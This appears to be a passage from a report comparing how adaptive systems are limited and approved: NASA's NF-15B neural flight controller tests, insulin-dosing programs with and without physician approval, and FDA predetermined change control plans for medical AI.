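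At a factor of −0.5, the network helped with most tasks. In formation flight, Pilot A's oscillation rating went from 1 to 4 with the failure and back to 1 with the network. Pilot B's rating for precise formation flying improved from 4 to 2, but Pilot B found sideways control in the tracking task slightly worse with the network. The failure was milder than the simulator had predicted, so the network had less to correct.

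Later flights used larger failures. Bosworth measured how far the strength of the pitch control loop could fall before the aircraft became unstable. Converted from decibels, the results were:

| Canard factor | Margin without learning | Margin with learning |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 46% | 52% |
| −1.0 | 30% | 53% |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% |
| −1.5 | 18% | 44% |
| −1.75 | 7% | not yet flown |

The network made a large difference in a severe failure, which is what an adaptive controller is for, but little difference in a mild one. However, these margins came after a fixed series of practice maneuvers, which a pilot might not have time for just after the aircraft was damaged.

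The weights also failed to settle. At a factor of −1.5, the pilot repeated a maneuver that swings the nose up and down faster and faster, and the weights changed again, with one reaching its cap. The aircraft followed the reference model more closely after the second maneuver, but the controller was reacting more strongly, which reduced a different safety margin, the one for rapid movements. With further learning, the controller might have set off vibrations in the airframe. The network learned only from tracking errors, so it had no information about either margin until oscillations began. Bosworth suggests including the stability margin in the learning.

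### Flying with a frozen stabilator

The second kind of damage was harder to handle. The engineers froze the left stabilator, one of the movable tail surfaces that provide most of the F-15's pitch and roll control, at its normal position for level flight (trim), or 2 or 4 degrees away. A pitch command then produced only half the intended pitch and a good deal of unwanted roll.

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, found no consistent improvement from learning. These are the ratings for precise formation flying, where lower is better:

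| Left stabilator frozen at | Pilot A, without learning | Pilot A, with learning | Pilot B, without learning | Pilot B, with learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trim | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2° from trim | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4° from trim | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

With the stabilator 2 degrees from trim, Pilot A found the aircraft quicker to respond and no longer felt the unwanted roll, which the network had reduced by about 30%. With the same failure and the same network, Pilot B got into a side-to-side oscillation. The network had learned from each pilot's flying and ended up with different weights for each.

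The pilots were also learning. Pilot A rated the first failure 5, but only 3 on a later flight without the network. Without realizing it, the pilots had begun moving the stick diagonally to cancel the unwanted roll. This made the network's benefit hard to measure, and Bomben and colleagues suggest using guest pilots who are not yet used to the failures. Two pilots and a handful of flights are also too few to show how much the network helped or harmed on average.

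### A limit that blocked the useful half of a correction

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced Pilot B's oscillation to one weight in the pitch network, which fed roll information into pitch control. This weight reduced unwanted pitching but also distorted the aircraft's response in roll. A weight in the roll network could have offset the distortion. When the researchers raised that second weight to its cap in a computer model, it restored the desired roll response.

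In flight, the second weight hardly changed. Formation flying mostly involves pitch, so the roll errors were small, and the dead zone removed all of them, even during the oscillation. This limit had allowed the first weight to change but blocked the change to the second weight that would have made the first change safe.

A tight limit can therefore do more harm than just slowing the learning. When a system's parts compensate for one another, blocking only some updates can leave the system worse off than if it had not learned at all. The weight caps may also have hurt performance. One pitch weight regularly reached its cap, and Bosworth and Williams-Hayes think a higher cap might have improved pitch tracking.

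The floating limiter caused fewer problems. Bomben and colleagues report no unnecessary disengagements in normal flying and a few in aggressive flying. In some of Larson and colleagues' simulations of the most severe failures, the limiter disengaged the network almost immediately. Those simulations used preprogrammed stick movements. The problem disappeared when the engineers instead used recordings of the stick movements of a human pilot, who had compensated for the damage.

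### Changing the limits between flights

The network could not change its own limits. Engineers at NASA and its partners set them, and the pilots supplied the figure for the maximum jolt. Many settings were in configuration files that the engineers could replace without rebuilding the flight software. They fixed some faults found in ground tests by replacing these files, then repeated a selection of the tests to check for regressions.

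The limits on maneuvers changed in a similar way. Bomben and colleagues initially wanted the aircraft itself to run a model of the forces on its airframe, as an automatic safety monitor, but the model needed too much memory. They used it on the ground instead, to choose maneuvers and watch the forces during flights. This was fortunate, because flight measurements kept showing that the model's limits needed adjusting, and each adjustment aboard the aircraft would have meant changing and retesting the flight control software.

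The frozen-stabilator results led to a larger redesign. The old networks had 23 dead zones, and Burken and colleagues found that some blocked nearly everything while others on the same axis blocked almost nothing. They replaced the 23 dead zones with one per axis. The network now ignored only errors below 2 degrees per second in roll.

Shrinking the old dead zones without other changes would have been risky. One input to the old networks was the fixed controller's own correction, which rose and fell with the error that the networks learned from. The weight on that input therefore tended to grow in one direction, and the dead zones were large partly to limit that growth. Burken and colleagues removed the input, slowed the networks' learning during violent maneuvers, and added a steady decay that shrank weights the aircraft no longer needed. They could then let the networks learn from smaller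 errors.

With the left stabilator frozen at trim, the largest roll error in a test maneuver was about 14 degrees per second without learning, about the same or worse with the old networks, and 7 with the new ones. The average rating for precise formation flying, where lower is better, was 4 without learning, 5 with the old networks and 3 with the new ones. Burken and colleagues caution that they would need more ratings to be definitive, but the measured errors show the same pattern.

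The improvement came from people studying flight records for months, which no automatic limit could have done in the air. The need for this work also exposes a weakness in the project's original promise to handle unforeseen damage. The engineers could set the floating limiter separately for each type and size of failure because they knew which failure was coming. Its pitch window, for example, could drift 50 times as fast just after the stabilator froze at trim as it could before. Bomben and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of tuning the system needed "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure".

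### Aviation rules on learning in operation

An experimental aircraft can fly with a network that nobody knows how to certify, but an airliner cannot. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides what US civil aircraft may carry. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned AI", which is static in use, from "learning AI", which adapts while it operates. The FAA wants different methods to show that each is safe. Its usual methods assume that a designer can explain every part of a design and take responsibility for it. This is already difficult for a network that has finished learning.

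The FAA considers this work possible during design and validation for learned AI, according to Urban Air Mobility News. AI that keeps learning can come to differ from the version that passed. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the agency's warning that such systems may adapt in ways that weaken "their original safety profile". The roadmap's chapter on aircraft certification covers learned AI. The FAA plans to start with lower-risk uses and names experimental aircraft and small drones as places to gain experience.

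The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that they cover systems trained from data and are meant for AI that assists people or works with them. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) called for monitoring after deployment and for configuration control, which means tracking exactly which version is in use. It said that model updates can affect how an AI system behaves, but did not state whether a system may update itself in flight.

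## Insulin doses set with a physician's approval or by the device alone

Insulin settings change over days or weeks, unlike the network weights on NASA's F-15, so a physician has time to approve each change. Some programs propose new doses and wait for a physician's decision. The iLet bionic pancreas, an insulin pump from the US company Beta Bionics, calculates its own doses, and neither the patient nor the physician can change them.

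### Why insulin settings need repeated adjustment

Insulin lowers blood glucose. People with type 1 diabetes make little or none of it and have to inject it or wear a pump. Many people with type 2 diabetes, whose bodies respond poorly to insulin, eventually need to take it too. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages blood vessels over the years, while too much can lower glucose enough to cause a coma or death. The usual target is 70 to 180 milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL). Trials often report "time in range", the percentage of time a patient's glucose stays there.

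A pump user has three main settings. The basal rate is the steady background flow of insulin. The carbohydrate ratio is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers. The correction factor is how far one unit lowers glucose. Tyler and Jacobs (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in Decision Support Systems for Type 1 Diabetes*, give the formula for bringing down a high reading:

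correction dose = (current glucose − target glucose) ÷ correction factor − insulin still active in the body

Suppose a patient's glucose is 220, the target is 120, one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50, and half a unit is still active from an earlier dose. The formula gives (220 − 120)/50 − 0.5, or 1.5 units. If the patient then becomes less sensitive to insulin, so that one unit lowers glucose by only 25, the right dose is 3.5 units, but the formula will keep giving 1.5 until someone changes the sensitivity setting.

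Insulin needs vary from day to day and from season to season, but Tyler and Jacobs note that patients may wait 12 to 24 weeks for a clinician to adjust their doses. A program that reviews the records clinicians use every week could find a wrong dose much sooner.

### Changing a patient's settings or changing the algorithm

In that example, only a number in the formula changed. A program that adjusts settings needs a second algorithm to determine from the patient's records when to change the 50 to a 25. An error in that algorithm, like one in a diagnostic rule, can harm every patient who uses it, whereas a bad setting usually shows up in the patient's next readings.

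DreaMed Advisor Pro is a program that proposes new insulin pump settings to physicians, based on 21 days of a patient's records. A physician can adopt new settings for a patient without asking the FDA. But the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* records that the maker had to apply to offer the program to people over 65, even though its inputs, outputs and method had not changed. A change to the algorithm may also need a new application, unless the FDA has authorized it in advance in a change plan.

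Developers may test a new algorithm on patients even when it is designed to give the same doses as the old one. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reviews seven randomized trials, including one of a neural network that imitates an existing pump algorithm. Its developers trained it on about 4.5 million simulated days of the original's decisions, so that a pump could calculate doses with much less computing. Given the same inputs, the two algorithms' doses differed by an average of 0.031 units of insulin an hour. The developers then compared them in patients during 20-hour hotel stays. Patients' glucose was in the target range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the original.

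### Doses that a physician approves

Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, tested an insulin-dosing program in a trial of 149 adult inpatients with poorly controlled type 2 diabetes at three hospitals in China. For half the patients, the program read the hospital record each day and recommended doses for the next 24 hours, which physicians confirmed or changed on their morning rounds. For the other half, senior physicians with more than ten years' experience chose the doses themselves.

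Over five days, time in range was 76.4% with the program and 73.6% with physicians alone. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.7 points worse to 8.0 points better with the program. Ying and colleagues had decided beforehand to call the program "noninferior" if they could rule out that it was more than 6 points worse. It met that standard, but the trial doesn't show that it was better. Neither group had an episode of severe hypoglycemia (dangerously low glucose). Physicians adopted 752 of the program's 760 recommendations, or 98.9%.

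An earlier six-month trial, ADVICE4U, compared Advisor Pro with physicians at specialist diabetes centers (Nimri, Battelino and colleagues, *Insulin dose optimization using an automated artificial intelligence-based decision support system*, 2020). According to Healio's *AI-based decision support tool optimizes insulin use for youths* (2020), the 108 participants were aged 10 to 21, had type 1 diabetes and used pumps. They received new settings every three weeks, guided either by the program or by the physicians. Time in range was 50.2% with the program and 51.6% with the physicians, again close enough to count as noninferior. Glucose was below 54 mg/dL, a more serious low, 1.3% of the time with the program and 1.0% with the physicians. All three severe events (two of hypoglycemia and one of ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin) happened in the physicians' group, but three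 are too few to show that the program was safer.

The FDA requires a health professional to approve Advisor Pro's advice before a patient first receives it, and the physician can reject or change any recommendation. Healio doesn't report how often physicians changed the advice in ADVICE4U, so it is unclear whether the 50.2% result came from a good program or from a weaker one whose mistakes physicians corrected.

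### Two readings of near-total adoption

In the hospital trial, patients treated with the program's advice did about as well as those of senior specialists. Physicians changed so little of the advice that their corrections can hardly explain this result, and the simplest explanation is that the advice was good. The ten physicians who filled in a questionnaire rated the program's safety 4.4 out of 5.

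They also gave it 4.2 out of 5 for saving time. Working out every dose independently before looking at the recommendation would save no time, so the physicians were probably checking whether each dose looked reasonable, which is quicker but catches fewer errors.

Tyler and Jacobs report that their program for type 1 diabetes matched endocrinologists' independent recommendations 67.9% of the time, roughly as often as the endocrinologists matched one another. If agreement is similar for hospital patients, the physicians who accepted 98.9% of doses must have accepted many that they wouldn't have chosen. That can be sensible when several doses would work. But the adoption rate then measures how often physicians found a dose acceptable, and a dose can look acceptable and still be wrong for the patient.

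Staff may even follow advice that they distrust. *Glucose control in intensive care* describes a program that advised staff on insulin in intensive-care units in Graz and Zurich. Staff overruled 59 of 3,285 recommendations (1.8%), with no significant difference between the two hospitals. In a questionnaire afterwards, 31 of 33 nurses in Graz rated the program's efficacy favorably, but only 2 of 18 in Zurich did. Few of the Zurich nurses replied, so critics may be overrepresented. Even so, a hospital can't safely assume that staff who follow 98% of recommendations think the advice is right.

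In 54 of the same 59 decisions, staff lowered the proposed dose, for instance from 15 units an hour to 5. This was the cautious choice, since low glucose is the more immediate danger. If a few of those cuts prevented a severe episode, the review was useful even though staff rarely intervened. Some of their reasons were weak, though, such as feeling uneasy about the proposed rate.

A physician's review adds most when the program lacks information. Advisor Pro doesn't account for a patient's full medical condition. It can't detect insulin the patient injected separately or the effect of other drugs that lower glucose. It also can't always detect whether a pump was adjusting insulin automatically when the data were collected, so the FDA summary tells physicians to check this and reject the advice if it was.

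Patients with such complications rarely appear in trials. Ying and colleagues excluded people who were pregnant, who had surgery during their stay, or who had severe heart, liver or kidney disease. Their 98.9% adoption rate therefore comes from patients for whom a physician probably had the least to add. On a general ward, physicians would likely overrule the program more often, and more of those decisions would matter. Adoption can be lower even among selected patients. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* reports a trial of another program in which physicians adopted 90.2% of the recommendations for 16 hospital patients.

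### How the iLet sets its own doses

Most automated pumps on the market need a clinician or patient to enter settings such as the basal rate and carbohydrate ratio. The iLet needs only the user's body weight. It begins dosing without a warm-up period and then continually adapts to the user's insulin needs (Russell, Beck and Damiano, 2022, *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes*). The iLet gets its glucose readings from a sensor under the skin.

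| What the user enters | What the iLet decides |
|---|---|
| Body weight, at the start | The first doses |
| A glucose target of 110, 120 or 130 mg/dL, which can differ for part of the day | Background insulin and correction doses |
| The meal (breakfast, lunch or dinner) and whether it is usual, larger or smaller in carbohydrate | The meal dose, of which it gives about 75% at once |
| A blood glucose reading, if the sensor isn't working | A correction dose based on that reading |

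When the sensor stops working, the iLet keeps delivering the background insulin pattern it has already worked out for that user. The user can't add insulin through the pump or alter a dose. The clinician can't either, as Kumar, Aakash and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas*.

With the iLet, the user can move the glucose target within a range of 20 mg/dL that the designers chose, and the device decides the rest. This reverses the arrangement in the bank's fraud filter, where people chose a range and the filter adjusted itself within it.

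The device has its own limits, including a maximum amount of insulin that its algorithms may give. Two children in the trial reached this maximum and still had long periods of high glucose. Since nobody treating them could raise the limit, their physicians prescribed a separate long-acting insulin to use alongside the pump. The limit was too low for these patients, which shows a drawback of giving clinicians no control over the settings. If a clinician could have raised the maximum for each child, the pump could have supplied the extra insulin and adjusted it as the child's needs changed. But a maximum that any clinic can raise offers less protection against a clinic's mistake. Russell and colleagues don't state the maximum and leave the details of the iLet's adaptation to an appendix.

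### What happened when nobody could change the doses

The trial included 326 people with type 1 diabetes, aged 6 to 79, at 16 US centers. For 13 weeks, 219 used the iLet, and 107 kept their usual treatment and wore the same kind of glucose sensor. Glycated hemoglobin, a blood measure that reflects average glucose over about three months, is ideally below 7%.

| | iLet | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
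| Glycated hemoglobin, before and after | 7.9%, then 7.3% | 7.7%, then 7.7% |
| Time in range, before and during | 51%, then 65% | 51%, then 54% |
| Episodes of severe hypoglycemia | 10 | 3 |
| Severe episodes per 100 participant-years | 17.7 | 10.8 |
| Unscheduled visits | 64, by 53 people | 12, by 9 people |

After adjustment for the groups' starting values, the iLet lowered glycated hemoglobin by half a percentage point more than usual treatment and increased time in range by 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. These gains are large for a system that requires less work from its users.

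The evidence on severe hypoglycemia is much less certain. The difference between 17.7 and 10.8 could easily be chance (P = 0.39), but the trial was too small to rule out a real increase. A rough calculation from the 10 and 3 episodes puts the iLet's true rate between about half and six times that of usual treatment. The sensor readings are more reassuring. Median time below 54 mg/dL was almost the same in both groups (0.3% and 0.2%), and Russell and colleagues could rule out an increase of more than 0.1 percentage points.

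About a quarter of iLet users made at least one unscheduled visit, compared with a twelfth of people on usual treatment. This suggests that patients still need clinicians even when no one has to approve their doses. However, people on usual treatment took their questions to their own doctors, so the trial probably missed some of those contacts.

A similar difference in recording distorts the count of adverse events, which was 244 with the iLet and 10 with usual treatment. Most of the 244 were episodes of high glucose after a failure of the infusion set, the tubing and small tube under the skin that deliver the insulin. The trial's rules required staff to report these failures only in the iLet group. Kumar and colleagues later combined several reports on the iLet and calculated that the odds of an adverse event were about 15 times as high with the iLet as with usual treatment, but that figure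 includes the same difference in reporting. They also treat the reports as separate trials with a total of 1,130 patients. Three of the four reports they list cover age groups or an extra treatment group from Russell and colleagues' trial, which planned to include 440 patients in total.

Their analysis therefore adds little about long-term safety. A 13-week trial could not have revealed a slow problem, such as doses that drift in the wrong direction over a year.

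Some of the iLet's benefit also probably came from automation in general, and the trial can't show how much came from preventing people from changing the doses. Of the 326 participants, about a third had been injecting insulin, a third used pumps with little or no automation, and a third already had partly automated pumps. Without the last group, the iLet's advantage in glycated hemoglobin rose slightly, from 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points.

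### When patients do the approving

Patients who inject insulin have to accept or change each dose themselves, and they have been harder to persuade than hospital physicians. The Advanced Bolus Calculator for Type 1 Diabetes (ABC4D) stores a patient's earlier meals as cases, with the insulin taken and the glucose that followed. It bases its advice for a new meal on a similar case, then adjusts that case if the resulting glucose is too high or too low. The patient approves only the dose, and the changes to the cases take effect without anyone's approval.

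Tyler and Jacobs report that in simulation, time in range for ten virtual adults using ABC4D rose from 75% to 82% after four weeks. A later randomized trial found no such benefit. Participants used ABC4D for 12 weeks and an ordinary, non-adaptive calculator for another 12. Rodrigues and colleagues report that among the 33 people analyzed, daytime time in range rose by 0.1 percentage points with ABC4D and 1.9 with the ordinary calculator, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants accepted 78.7% of ABC4D's meal doses and 93.5% of the ordinary calculator's. When they changed a recommended dose, they tended to cut it by more with ABC4D than with the ordinary calculator.

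Rodrigues and colleagues suggest that low trust may have reduced the benefit. This is plausible, because patients can't benefit from a program that learns to recommend larger doses if they keep injecting the smaller ones. But the patients may have been right to refuse, since they knew if they were about to exercise or felt ill, and some of ABC4D's adjustments may have been wrong. The trial didn't show which of the rejected recommendations were correct.

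The acceptance rates vary a good deal between systems:

| System | Who reviewed the dose | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital program in the 149-patient trial | Physicians | 98.9% |
| Intensive-care program in Graz and Zurich | Unit staff | 98.2% |
| Ordinary calculator in the ABC4D trial | Patients | 93.5% |
| Hospital program in the 16-patient trial | Physicians | 90.2% |
| PEPPER | Patients | 87% |
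| ABC4D | Patients | 78.7% |

PEPPER, another program that learns from stored meals, adds safety limits on the recommended dose. In a randomized trial, these limits restricted about 5% of recommendations for a typical participant. Physicians in the 149-patient trial changed about 1%. An automatic limit can therefore intervene more often than a human reviewer, but the two systems are too different to show which intervened more usefully. Participants' glucose was in range 62.5% of the time with PEPPER and 58.4% with a standard calculator, a difference that could also be due to chance. People had to revise PEPPER's stored cases by hand, which Rodrigues and colleagues think could make it hard to use widely.

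Adaptive dosing advice can improve patients' blood sugar control. In *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults*, 84 people with type 1 diabetes used either an app that recommended new doses each week or a non-adaptive calculator. Over 12 weeks, the app reduced glycated hemoglobin by 0.4 percentage points more than the calculator did. The app adjusted long-acting insulin as well as meal doses, and the trial's participants had more room to improve because they started with poor control (an average glycated hemoglobin of 8.6%).

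### A trial that would isolate approval

None of these trials compares the same algorithm with and without human approval. The hospital trial and ADVICE4U compared a program with physicians, and the iLet trial compared a device with a mixture of other treatments. In the ABC4D trial, patients had to approve the doses from both calculators. In *Decision Support Tool for Self-Management of Insulin Dosing in Type 1 Diabetes*, Nimri, Weizman Demri and colleagues sent a program's recommendations directly to patients, but had no comparison group.

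Two other trials in Rodrigues and colleagues' review come closer to comparing human approval with automatic adjustment. One tested two automated pump systems that detect exercise through a smartwatch. The first system adjusted insulin by itself, while the second asked the user to confirm the exercise and then made a preset reduction. The automatic system kept average glucose lower in the two hours after exercise, at about 131 mg/dL against 144. But over the full 76 hours, users spent slightly more time in the target glucose range with the system that asked for confirmation, 75.5% against 71.2%. The two systems used different dosing algorithms, so the confirmation step may not explain either difference.

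The other trial tested a voice assistant for people with type 2 diabetes. Clinicians approved the dosing rules beforehand, and patients reported their morning glucose to the assistant, which immediately gave them new doses. Patients using the assistant reached a suitable dose in a median of 15 days, while most patients under ordinary care had not reached one after 56 days. The assistant made an average of 7.3 dose changes per patient, compared with 1.6 under ordinary care, and nobody had severe hypoglycemia. This small trial suggests that waiting for a clinician can delay effective treatment. However, the rules never changed during the trial, and more frequent contact may account for some of the benefit.

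A better trial would give every patient the same algorithm, the same data and the same maximum change in dose, and randomly assign them to three groups. In the approval group, a physician would accept or change each new setting before it took effect. In the immediate group, each setting would take effect at once. In the delayed group, each setting would take effect automatically after the usual time for a physician's review. Comparing the approval and delayed groups would show the effect of the physician's judgment, and comparing the immediate and delayed groups would show the effect of the wait. The researchers would also record each physician's changes and the time spent on them.

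Such a trial would have to be large to detect a difference in severe hypoglycemia. If the rate were 10.8 per 100 participant-years with approval, comparing two of the groups would take roughly 1,400 participant-years for an 80% chance of detecting a 50% increase. The iLet trial had about 80 participant-years.

Physicians would also change few of the settings if they behaved as they did in the hospital trial, so nearly all patients in the approval group would get what the algorithm proposed. Randomizing only the disputed doses would be more efficient. Whenever a physician wanted to make a small change, the trial would randomly assign the patient either the physician's dose or the algorithm's. No ethics committee should allow this for a dose that the physician considers dangerous, so the physician's decision would always stand in those cases, and independent specialists would judge them afterwards.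 At the hospital trial's rate of 8 changes in 760 recommendations, collecting 200 disputed doses would take about 19,000 recommendations.

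## US authorization in advance for changes to medical AI

According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the maker of a medical device, such as an insulin-dosing program, generally needs a new application for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or that gives it a new purpose. For the highest-risk devices, any effect on safety or effectiveness can require an application.

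These rules work for a product that changes every few years, but they suit a learning system badly because retraining a model on new patients is meant to change how well it performs. A company that retrained every month could need to file twelve applications a year, and patients would keep using the older version during each review.

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the FDA decide on changes to a device before the company makes them. The company describes the changes it intends to make, and how it will test them, in its application for the device.

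### From a discussion paper to a law

The FDA proposed such plans in an April 2019 discussion paper on medical software that uses machine learning. Congress gave them a firm legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a change needs no new application if it is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved. The FDA webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) points out that the section covers every kind of device and did not need guidance to take effect.

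The FDA published draft guidance for AI devices in April 2023 and the final text on December 4, 2024. The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025), followed in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the same three-part plan and the same six worked examples in the August text. The guidance is advisory, so a company may take another approach that satisfies the law.

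### What goes into a plan

One of the FDA's examples is a hypothetical monitor for intensive-care units. It analyzes signals such as blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms.

The plan opens with a description of modifications, which lists each change and the performance it must reach. For the monitor, false alarms must fall significantly while sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, stays within a set margin of the original's. The FDA recommends listing only a limited number of specific changes that the company can test. These changes may improve measured performance, let the device accept new inputs (such as scans from another maker's machine), or adapt it to a subgroup of the patients it already serves, but they can't give it a new intended use.

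Next comes the modification protocol, which explains how the company will make and check each change. It has four components:

- Data management: how the company will collect new cases, establish the correct answer for each, and keep the test cases away from the people developing the model. Test cases should generally come from different hospitals than the training cases.
- Retraining: which parts of the model may change, and what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or signs that patients have changed.
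- Performance evaluation: the measures, the statistical methods and the pass marks. If an update fails, the company must record the failure and leave the update out. It may test again only if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan.
- Update procedure: how the new version reaches users, what the company tells them, how it monitors the device afterwards, and when it would roll the update back.

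The FDA wants each new version compared with both the original device and the latest version. Its example gives no figures, but suppose the original monitor detects 90% of emergencies and an update may lose at most 2 percentage points. If the company compared each version only with the one before, five updates could each lose 2 points and pass, leaving sensitivity at 80%. Comparison with the original would stop the second update, much as the outer limit did on the F-15.

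The last part of the plan is an impact assessment. The company describes the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias against some patients, and then considers the changes together. Retraining the monitor and connecting it to a new blood-pressure sensor might each be safe alone, but the combination could fail if the company retrained the monitor only on readings from the old sensor.

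### Who makes the change, and on which devices

The plan must state whether each change is manual or automatic. The FDA calls a change manual if it involves any human input, review or decision, and automatic if software implements it. The plan must also state whether a change is global, meaning the same on every device, or local, meaning different for particular hospitals or patients. The intensive-care monitor could change in any of four ways:

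| | Global | Local |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | The company retrains the model, checks it and sends it to every hospital | The company retrains a version for one hospital and checks it |
| Automatic | Software retrains and tests the model, then sends it to every hospital | Each monitor retrains itself on its own hospital's patients |

The FDA advises that it may help to set "boundaries or guardrails" that define the range of automatic updates, but it doesn't specify any. It says only that automatic updates add complexity, that it will weigh the benefits and risks of each device, and that companies should discuss their proposals with it early. In all six of its examples, the manufacturer makes the change.

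Automatic local changes are probably the hardest to authorize, because each hospital's version needs its own evidence. A hospital with 40 emergencies a year could estimate its monitor's sensitivity only to within about 9 percentage points, far too imprecise to enforce a margin of 2 points. A guardrail would have to work without that evidence, for instance by keeping the alarm threshold within a range the company had already tested at many hospitals.

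For manual changes, a plan combines preset limits with human approval. The FDA sets the limits and no longer decides on individual changes, but quality rules still require the manufacturer to review, approve and document each design change. A person therefore usually approves the update, but that person works for the company that wants to release it.

### A faster scan and a new drug dose

In another of the FDA's examples, an imaging system comes packaged with an imaging drug, and an AI model highlights possible cancers as the images appear. The plan allows the company to retrain the model to find them faster, but only if sensitivity and specificity don't fall below set levels. (Specificity is the share of cases without the disease that the model correctly leaves unmarked.) Retraining makes image processing 20% faster, and accuracy is statistically equivalent to the original model's, so the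 company can release the update without a new application.

The FDA doesn't give the accuracy levels. Suppose the plan requires a sensitivity of at least 90%, and the faster model finds 92% of the cancers in its test. If the test included 300 cancers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 89% to 95%, so the true figure could still be below 90%. With 1,000 cancers, the interval runs from about 90.3% to 93.7%, all above 90%, so the model passes. If the plan gave only the 90% figure, the company could decide after the test how much certainty it needed. The FDA therefore wants the statistical method and the pass mark fixed in advance.

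The company then wants to sell a version for use with a different dose of the drug. This needs a new application, even if the model would pass every test in the plan. A new dose could change both the images the model receives and the drug's side effects. The plan's tests were not designed to detect either change, which was also the problem with the bank's night-time rule.

Three of the other examples draw the line in similar places:

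| Device | Covered by the plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Skin-lesion software | Running on more phones whose cameras meet a set standard | Using a heat-sensing camera, or giving the software to patients |
| X-ray software that finds misplaced feeding tubes | Finding more of them, and working with more X-ray machines | Finding collapsed lungs too |
| Ventilator software | Better settings for one group of patients at particular sites | The same improvement, if the company departs from the plan's method of checking it |

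The ventilator example is the strictest. The plan listed the change, but the company had to replace the planned method for establishing the correct answers. The new method might have been just as good, but the FDA had not reviewed it.

### Revising a plan

A company can't widen its own plan, and the FDA expects most revisions to need a new application, because changing what the company may do, or how it must test, can affect safety as much as changing the device. If the device has hardly changed, the FDA will focus its review on the revised plan, and it recommends that companies submit a version with the changes marked. A shorter application may be enough if there are well-established methods for evaluating the revision.

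Each device can have only one authorized plan at a time, and the plan applies to the version of the device that the FDA reviewed with it. If the company makes a significant change outside the plan, it must resubmit the plan with the modified device. If the FDA and a company can't agree on a plan, the company can withdraw it, and the FDA may authorize the device without one.

A device that departs from its plan generally counts as "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seek to have it seized or ask a court to stop its sale.

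Section 515C also limits when competitors can use an updated device as a comparison for their own. Many devices reach the US market through a 510(k) application, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older product has changed under a plan, the company must compare its product with the version from before those changes. Otherwise, an update that the FDA had never examined individually could become the standard for other companies' devices. The updated version can serve as a comparison once the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

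### Fibresolve's second version

IMVARIA, a company in Berkeley, California, has used a plan to update Fibresolve, a program that analyzes chest CT scans to help physicians diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring disease of the lungs that is hard to distinguish from more than 200 related conditions. The FDA authorized this plan in 2024 together with the first version of the program. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include IMVARIA staff, describes the second version.

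Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second neural network, which also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath), and combines the two networks' results. If the extra information is missing, version 1 handles the case alone.

The plan required version 2 to meet the same targets as the original, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. The company also had to rule out that version 2 was more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure. IMVARIA ran both versions on the same 300 patients:

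| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with IPF whom it identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Patients without IPF whom it correctly ruled out | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

Version 2 passed. The two versions gave different results for only ten patients, and judging from the figures, version 2 was right about eight of them. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in nine. The update therefore looks safe, but there is only weak evidence that it is an improvement.

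The 30% target was probably stricter in practice than the 10-point margin, which seems generous for a program that finds only 41% of cases. With 83 IPF patients, a program has to identify about 33 to show with reasonable confidence that its true sensitivity is above 30%. Version 1 had identified 34, so an update that identified more than one or two fewer would have failed.

The choice of test patients is easier to criticize. Their records date from 2005 to 2018, and IMVARIA had already used them to test version 1. Reusing them makes the comparison more precise, and none of them appeared in the training data. But if a company tests several updates on the same 300 people and releases the one that scores best, that score will partly reflect luck. In its guidance, the FDA asks companies how they will prevent this and how they will keep their data relevant as scanners and patients change.

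### Devices that retrain themselves

People at IMVARIA designed, trained and tested Fibresolve's second version; the device did not learn it in use. When the FDA finalized its guidance in December 2024, MedTech Dive reported that AI devices on the US market were "locked", meaning their algorithms could not change over time. There is no clear evidence that the FDA has authorized a self-retraining device since then.

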